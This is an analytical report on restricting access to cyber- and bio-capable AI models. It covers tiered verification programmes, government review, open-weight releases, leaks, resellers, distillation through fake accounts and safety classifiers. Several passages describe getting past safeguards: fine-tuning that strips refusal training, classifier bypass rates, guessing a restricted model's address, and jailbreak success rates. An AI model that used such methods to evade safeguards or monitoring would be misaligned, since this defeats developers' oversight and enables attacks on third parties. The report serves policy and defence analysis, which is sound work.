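Trusted access means giving vetted users capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. A classifier works from the text of a request, which usually doesn't show why someone sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, a request that reads the same whether they want to repair the code or attack it. Checking who the user is gives the developer more evidence about the purpose of the request.

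OpenAI began piloting Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Users could ask for trusted status to do riskier security work, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still banned data theft, malware and unauthorised testing. It has since made security versions of its newer models, including GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in a comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

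Anthropic's counterpart has three levels, with rules that the company sets out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack programs. Only organisations can apply, and they must show evidence such as professional certificates, earlier test reports or public credit for finding a flaw. The target is two weeks, but demand has made reviews slower. At most 75 people per organisation can use it.
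- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government, sets no target date and allows at most 25 users.

Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data. It normally stores members' requests and answers for monitoring, though some organisations that already have zero data retention can keep it. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic does not yet allow products that let clients prompt the model directly.

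Anthropic tested whether the access levels differ in practice by having the model attempt multi-stage attacks, and Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The classifiers blocked every attempt by the public version at the first prompt. They blocked 46 of 50 attempts at the Defense level and none at the Red Team level, where the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. Because 8% of attempts got past the Defense classifiers, a dishonest person with Defense Access would have some chance of getting help with an attack.

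A developer also has to choose how strict its vetting should be. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them intend harm. A check that catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else admits 10 dangerous users and turns away 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98% of the people it rejects are harmless. A looser check that catches 80% and wrongly rejects 1% would admit 20 dangerous users and turn away 999 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but any check on a mostly honest group will have this problem. The looser check makes sense if each dangerous user can do only limited damage, and the stricter one if a single user could black out a city. This is a good reason to offer several levels of access and ask for more evidence at the higher ones.

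Biology has separate access programmes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to give a few researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now takes applications for Mythos 5.2. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers institutions' biosafety and security controls and restricts its equivalent to select institutions that have service agreements with it, so researchers outside them can use only the ordinary model.

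### When a government takes part in the decision

Until the summer of 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their models and in what form. On June 2 the White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. According to RUSI's commentary, the government gets its preview before any other partner.

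OpenAI was affected within a month. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 government-approved customers, which it did not name. OpenAI said its risk threshold had not been crossed but acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" and that it expected to widen access within weeks. GPT-6 Astra has since replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's leading model.

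In this case the government influenced both the timing of the release and the list of customers, which is much more than previewing the model. OpenAI could in theory have refused. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI knew the government could turn a request into an order.

The EU's AI Act grants a similar power more openly. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. Hurel contrasts these published powers with the American order's secret threshold. The European rules also have gaps, since the code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term.

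The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of voluntary commitments on how companies run their own safety work. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

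The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own release policy, for example whether it finished its tests before choosing partners. The standards, which the task force has yet to issue, will determine whether auditors also judge if the policy was a good one.

### The case against restriction

Supporters of restricted access argue that it gives defenders time. According to Anthropic, Glasswing's partners used that time to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, of which more than 33,000 were critical or high in severity. Those figures come from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of the respondents said how many flaws they had fixed.

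Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined different records, Anthropic's public list of disclosures. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings, 2,736 of which were on the list. The list showed fixes for 202, which is 7% of the listed flaws and 0.8% of all the findings. Some fixes may be missing from the list, but a head start helps only if people use it to fix flaws. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

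In September, Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its partners. This could mean that restricting access worked, but VulnCheck found roughly the same rate for vulnerabilities in general, so it may only mean that attackers ignore most flaws. Mythos Preview was not released to everyone in April, so no comparison can show which explanation is right.

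#### Defenders and researchers left out

Critics of Glasswing said Anthropic should have let many more researchers try the model and start using it for defence. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. According to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), about 200 organisations had access in early June, which would be one in a thousand if 200,000 needed it.

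The company could answer that it chose the partners whose software the most people rely on. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, hospitals and small businesses get the fix too, without having to use the model. But many organisations also run their own software, or old equipment that its maker no longer updates, and Apple's fixes don't protect those systems.

Access has widened a good deal since then. Regional hospitals, town utilities, open-source maintainers and independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access. The price has also fallen. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $1,200 at Mythos 5.2's price, down from $3,750 at Mythos Preview's. Anthropic gives open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and in August it put Mythos 5 into a product that scans customers' code (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos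 5 to more defenders*). Such services are a sensible compromise because they give a small organisation a list of its flaws without letting anyone there direct the model at someone else's system.

Academics have gained less. An individual researcher can get Defense Access, but someone who studies how AI systems carry out attacks needs a higher level. Anthropic describes the applicants for Red Team Access as companies' own testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. A university can apply as an organisation, but it would have to fit one of those descriptions. Hurel reports that some security researchers have also noted a lack of understanding about what kind of access companies have given them.

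#### Power over access

A developer that chooses which companies get early access gives them an advantage over their competitors. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and compete with smaller firms that did not have the model. Early access can help these companies improve their products as well as protect their own systems. Publishing the weights would remove this advantage but would also give attackers the model.

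Governments outside the United States have a stronger complaint, because a hospital in France can lose a model through a decision in Washington over which France has no say. Hurel expects this to push other countries towards building their own models or using Chinese open-weight ones. If she is right, restricting access will move some users to models that no American developer can monitor, which would weaken one of the main arguments for restriction.

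She also warns that the government can capture the companies, because each now negotiates alone. A developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to offer officials early access and little reason to refuse a bad request. A published standard would at least let it point to terms that also apply to its competitors.

#### Companies judging their own models

Anthropic unintentionally showed how much release decisions depend on a company's own judgment. On June 2 it wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later it released Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as robust enough for a general release. The tests may have finished that week, or the first statement may have been out of date when it appeared. Outsiders could not tell which, and no outside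 body had to approve the launch.

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI had similar models and the same stated aim of helping defenders, but Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations and OpenAI to hundreds. Both choices are defensible, but neither followed a shared rule about how dangerous a model must be before a company limits access, or how many people should then have it.

Companies can reply that they know their models best and that an official body would be slower. The government's record also gives little reason to think it would choose better, because it has not published the criteria it used to approve OpenAI's 20 customers. Hurel accepts that formal standards take time and proposes starting with a common vocabulary for levels of access, and published criteria for what triggers a review and what earns trusted status.

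Anthropic's programme already meets part of that proposal. Anthropic publishes a description of the evidence it wants for most kinds of application, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. However, they must reapply to Anthropic, and the published rules do not mention an appeal to anyone else.

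## Releasing the weights: what can no longer be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the kind of control that OpenAI had over AI Dungeon. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control access and withdraw the model.

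The developer can still publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. Firms that have built products on the old version keep its flaws until they choose to update, and someone who downloaded the model because of a flaw has no reason to update. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a real barrier to casual misusers, but not to motivated ones, who can find another copy or already have one.

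### Why the safeguards come off

When a developer publishes only a model's weights, the model loses its filters but keeps its refusals, which the developer trained into the weights. But refusal training usually changes little of what the model learned in pre-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that describes the result as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Further training can remove the wrapper.

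According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safeguards, including some designed to resist tampering, fail within several hundred training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). Their own longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. At that speed, 500 steps take about 50 minutes. Their model had 6.9 billion parameters, and retraining a leading open model, which can have hundreds of billions, costs much more. But only one person has to do it, because they can then share the altered copy.

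Safeguards can also disappear by accident. One of the strongest defences of this kind quickly stopped working when the researchers trained their models further on harmless encyclopaedia text. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore remove a protection without knowing it.

### What people gain from open weights

A clinic can run an open model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. Researchers can examine and alter the model's internals, as Angell and colleagues had to in order to estimate very rare failures. No provider can change or discontinue a copy that users have downloaded. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, a firm abroad that relied on downloaded weights would have been unaffected.

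Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples from places that commercial developers neglect. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its examples are good. They support publishing small or specialised models more than publishing the most capable ones, because tasks like diagnosing cassava disease don't require a model that can attack a corporate network.

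Competition is a stronger argument for publishing capable models. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. Defenders benefit from these low prices too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

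### The marginal-risk argument

Supporters of open release often argue that critics should instead measure marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The argument starts from the claim that a release is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it. If a fraudster would have written the same email with last year's model, releasing this year's model has not added a victim. The claim is hard to dispute, and people already judge textbooks and search engines that way.

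It then claims that people who want to do harm have substitutes, such as older open models, web searches, hired help or a jailbroken commercial model. How true this is depends on the harm. Anyone can already get a convincing scam email, but in early 2026 very few people could have found thousands of serious flaws in well-tested software.

The argument also holds only if the new model is little better than those substitutes, which has to be tested. A fair test compares the best substitute with the new model after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it for harm. OpenAI did part of this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained harmful versions and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

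If all of this holds, a release does little extra harm, and even modest benefits can justify it. That conclusion is sound for one release but can fail for a series. Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of some harm by 5% over its previous level. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, because the baseline it uses already includes the earlier releases, but together the ten raise the risk by 63%. Measuring every release against the risk on one fixed date would show the total increase.

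#### A baseline that keeps moving

Assessing marginal risk also requires knowing what the models already in circulation can do. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well behind the best closed American models. Z.ai then trained the same base model further to produce GLM-5.3, which more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says this ability "developed faster than we expected".

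People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore already had much of what Z.ai had used to make the stronger model, although few had Z.ai's skill and computing power. Anyone who assessed the June release by what GLM-5.2 could do that month underestimated what others might eventually make of it. The same mistake leads testers to overestimate the effect of the next release, because they set the baseline too low and attribute to the new model abilities that were already within reach.

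A low test score does not establish the baseline either. NIST, the US standards institute, published a test in which Kimi K3, another Chinese model, failed in all 41 attempts to write an attack that took full control of its target. The strongest models averaged 20 successes. With only 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be about 7%, and it could be higher with better tools or more training.

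In response to its discovery, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners access during that time and then published the weights. The delay could help only with what Z.ai learned in those two weeks. If a partner had found something alarming in the third week, Z.ai could have warned people but not withdrawn the model.

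### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Further training can bring back knowledge that a model merely hides, so some researchers try to stop the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues did this with knowledge related to biological threats, using harmless material as a stand-in. They removed the pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, about 8% of the total. In one version, they used a small classifier late in training to put harmless biology texts back. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

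The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general tests and scored no better than chance on one of the two tests of threat-related knowledge. They also resisted attacks that trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after pre-training could withstand.

In absolute terms, the training still takes only 17 hours on two chips, and the researchers concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time. The harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would need scarcer expertise.

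The method also has gaps that more filtering will not close. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Adding a second defence after pre-training helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent abusive language or willingness to help with a crime, probably because these don't depend on a few specialised facts. Skill at attacking software may be just as hard to filter out, since much of it comes from the same material that teaches ordinary programming.

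Work in 2026 has made the approach look more promising, though mostly in small models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in the larger ones. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and also repeatedly adjusted the model during pre-training to make it worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also did more damage to what the model was supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved with size. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so both results come from models far smaller than those that cause the most concern.

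Filtering training data also removes useful material and misses some harmful material. Unwanted passages often sit inside useful documents, so deleting whole documents throws away too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to solve this by filtering individual words and word fragments. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the model's internal activity could still be used to predict how virulent a virus was, about as well as that of a model trained without the filter. A test of Evo 2's ordinary output alone could have missed this.

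### How much time a closed release buys

Keeping a powerful model closed protects people only until someone releases the weights of an equally capable one. Researchers estimate how long that takes by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag in general ability. On December 3, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

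The gap is wider for attacks on software. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index built by the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June 9, so the open weights followed about five months later.

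| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Cyber ability on simulated networks | About 5 months |

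For planning, it is reasonable to assume that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by about five months, with a likely range of four to seven. The gap could shrink if developers get better at distillation, or grow if closed models make another sudden jump. AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, which would make the true gap a little shorter.

Project Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview in early April. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better on cyber tests, so these partners had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. The organisations that joined in June had five months. A regional hospital that first got access in October, through Anthropic's wider application system, had a few weeks at most, although it could have bought scans of its code from August onwards. The open-weight equivalent came out about a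 month before the earliest date in Anthropic's June forecast.

#### What five months means for patching

Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get it onto every affected machine. Suppose the work up to publishing the fix takes 75 days, and half of the remaining machines install it in each 30 days after that. If the gap is G days, the share of machines still exposed when the open model arrives is

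2^(−(G − 75)/30)

If a product runs on 100,000 machines, about 71,000 are still exposed after a gap of three months (90 days), 18,000 after five months and 4,400 after seven. The 75 and 30 days are invented, but under the formula, finishing the fix a month sooner protects as many machines as keeping the model closed for another month. Developers and software makers can therefore gain time by making repairs faster, even if they cannot influence when a rival publishes its weights.

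The number of flaws makes fixing them harder. To fix within five months the 33,000 or more serious flaws that Glasswing's partners reported, developers would have to repair about 220 a day. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects and that these had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years. Ordinary maintenance would not have removed them within a few months.

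The formula also underestimates the risk to old equipment. A phone or browser that updates itself may be safe within days of a fix, but a hospital scanner whose maker has stopped issuing updates will be exposed however long the gap lasts, though its owner can use the time to replace it or disconnect it from the internet. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so machines without the fix become easier targets even before the open model is released.

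## Keeping restricted access restricted

Defenders keep their head start only while nobody else can use the restricted model. The developer has to reject applicants who lie about themselves and prevent approved customers from passing on their access, deliberately or by accident. The second task is harder because it depends on people and computers outside the developer's control.

### What a provider can check

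| Check | What it can prove | What it costs legitimate users | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Someone can pay with this card or account | Exclusion, if they have no accepted card | Whether the card is stolen, or who is really paying |
| Identity document | A real person matches the document | Time, privacy, and rejection if their papers don't qualify | Who will use the account afterwards |
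| Employer | The organisation exists and the applicant may act for it | Paperwork, and exclusion of people who work alone | Who really controls the organisation |
| Stated purpose | What the applicant was willing to put in writing | Delay, and disclosure of confidential plans | Whether the statement is true or will stay true |
| Location | Where the connection seems to come from | Exclusion of honest people in blocked countries | Where the user is, if the traffic passes through another country |
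| Nationality | Citizenship, if the document records it | Exclusion because of a passport | What the person will do, or who else will see the answers |

Payment details are weak evidence of who a customer is, but they can help link accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods among the signs that a group of accounts was working together for DeepSeek.

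Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Persona, an outside company, collects and stores the images. Anthropic rejects scans, digital driving licences, student cards and employee badges. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets similar rules and lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to open hundreds. OpenAI does not explain individual refusals, and its staff cannot override them. In August 2025 a customer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had refused them access even though Persona had accepted their documents.

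Both companies ask businesses for a legal name, an address and a registration number, but a shell company can have all three. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax used a company with no obvious link to itself to run a service offering access to American models.

A customer can also be located in one country and owned by a company in another. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google confirmed they serve Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because US export controls did not extend to Singapore. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned subsidiaries wherever they are, so it has to find out who owns a customer as well as where the customer is.

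Few providers know their users' nationalities. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to both for every customer instead of sorting customers by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

#### Why none of this shows intent

Some of Anthropic's biology cases would have been hard to judge even if every document and statement was truthful. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also covered toxins that cause paralysis. In another case, a grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help people design vaccines, but it can also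 make the virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military institute.

Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access, which would require evidence about the person and their institution and keep records of use. This is reasonable, mostly because people who have given their real names have more to lose if they misuse the model, but a researcher whose government wants the work done has much less to fear.

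Blocking by country also affects many harmless users. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The Mythos Preview incident

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

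The users reportedly belonged to a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased models. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named other models' addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the guess drew on information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

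Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence of any effect beyond those systems. Techopedia noted that the company had not said when the access took place or whether anyone had removed data. The date, the guessed address, the contractor's role and the group's harmless motives therefore come only from press reports, most of which repeat Bloomberg's.

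The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access, but it could not show what the group had done over the previous two weeks. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. That finding is consistent with the group's account, but it covers only what Anthropic could detect.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at Glasswing's member companies had probably been given access, so a leak was "bound to happen". He also said China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easy it had been in this case.

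An employee of a real contractor with a real name and a legitimate job could pass every check in the table above. Each partner adds many such people, along with their passwords, computers and suppliers, none of which the developer manages. The developer can still limit the damage. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving outside testers only the access they need, ending it on a set date and planning as if someone will break in. The same rules would suit partners and contractors. If each person can use only the models their job requires, guessing another model's address won't let them use it.

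### The chance of a leak among 150 partners

Suppose 150 organisations have access to a model, the number Anthropic added to Glasswing in June, and each has a 1% chance of leaking that access within a year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%, over the year and about 47% over a head start of five months. To bring the yearly probability down to 10%, each organisation would need to cut its risk to about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400.

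The 1% figure is invented, and real partners are not independent. Many use the same cloud services, contractors and login software, so one failure can expose several of them. Suppose the 150 partners form 15 groups of ten, and the partners in each group leak only when their shared supplier fails, in which case all ten leak. If each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the probability of at least one leak drops to 14%, but any leak would involve ten partners. If all 150 partners depended on a single supplier, the probability would be only 1%, but they would all leak at once. In all these cases, an average of 1.5 partners would leak each year.

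The lower figures should give a developer little comfort, because a shared supplier usually adds to a partner's own weaknesses rather than replacing them. One leak can also lead to another, as reportedly happened with the stolen Mercor data. This raises the expected number of leaks but does not change the chance of the first. A developer that reviews its partners one at a time will miss these connections unless it also asks which suppliers they share.

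### Resold access and stolen accounts

People who cannot get an account can buy access from someone who has one. A reseller passes its customers' requests to the model and returns the answers, so the provider sees only the reseller. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

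Banning a reseller may not stop it for long. The chikungunya application came through a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, including some at military institutes. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location. The platform's operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Meanwhile, the scientists kept reaching Claude through Anthropic's partners with zero data retention.

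Some intruders use a legitimate customer's account. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even perfect verification of the key's owner would not by itself have stopped them.

Even users may not know which model is answering them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. It used a network of 5,380 fake accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One of the customers whose requests it forwarded, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a person they were tracking.

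### Distillation through false accounts

Chinese developers used much of this hidden access for distillation. They especially wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, because another model can learn more from it than from an answer alone. Distillation can be done without the model's weights or any dangerous requests, so each message can look ordinary.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 false accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Fraudsters most often exploited programmes for education, security research and startups, so Anthropic tightened its checks on applicants to those programmes.

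Other American companies have reported similar campaigns. Google disclosed an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) described a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying its models.

Anthropic's September report gave higher figures. The daily averages below assume that the activity lasted throughout each period.

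| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | False accounts that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
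| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

In February Anthropic had attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

Usage limits on each account do little when someone spreads their use across thousands of accounts. In a June letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to more than 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

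Identity checks would make such a campaign more expensive. If every account needed a different person with a genuine document, and people rented out their identities for a hypothetical $50 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $1.25 million. That would be too much for a small fraudster, but little for a company that might otherwise spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a leading model. Anthropic doesn't check everyone, but it can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. This spares most honest customers the check but gives a copier some time before Anthropic notices.

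Account checks also cannot stop people from selling answers they already have. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through apps and intermediaries that logged and sold their conversations.

#### How strong the evidence is

Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. Three US agencies have since backed the general accusation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that their joint advisory in September named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

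*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian said the accusations were meant to hold back China's progress and pointed out that distillation is a common technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the copying of its model without permission.

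Restricting access seems to have protected Anthropic's strongest model. By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and all the campaigns it had found targeted models that anyone could buy. Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the public version with extra safeguards, and gave up. It then turned to another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Shortly afterwards, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability it said was a surprise. If Anthropic's account is right, one developer's strict safeguards protect a capability only until someone trying to copy it finds a similar model with weaker safeguards.

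### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals the weights gets the complete model, which neither an account nor a distilled copy provides. The developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over an open-weight release.

Hurel and colleagues list model theft among seven security risks of giving outside testers access, and the deepest access they describe includes the model's weights. Partners who use only an API never hold the weights, so if one of them leaks its access, the developer can close the account. This is a good reason to keep even trusted partners on the API unless their work requires examining the model's internals.

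## Detecting misuse on the developer's own service

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can check every request and answer. Software has to do most of this checking, because a popular model receives far more requests than people could read. The developer must decide how many harmless requests it will block to catch the harmful ones, and how much customer data it needs to store.

### How a safety classifier works

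A safety classifier runs alongside the main model and scores how likely each exchange is to be harmful. It processes the user's request and often the answer too, as the main model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or sends the request to a weaker model. The developer can retrain the classifier or move the threshold without changing the main model.

Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about which content to block and which to allow. Its researchers turn the rules into examples and train classifiers on them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against a protected one. The classifiers also made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary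 users' requests and use about 24% more computation.

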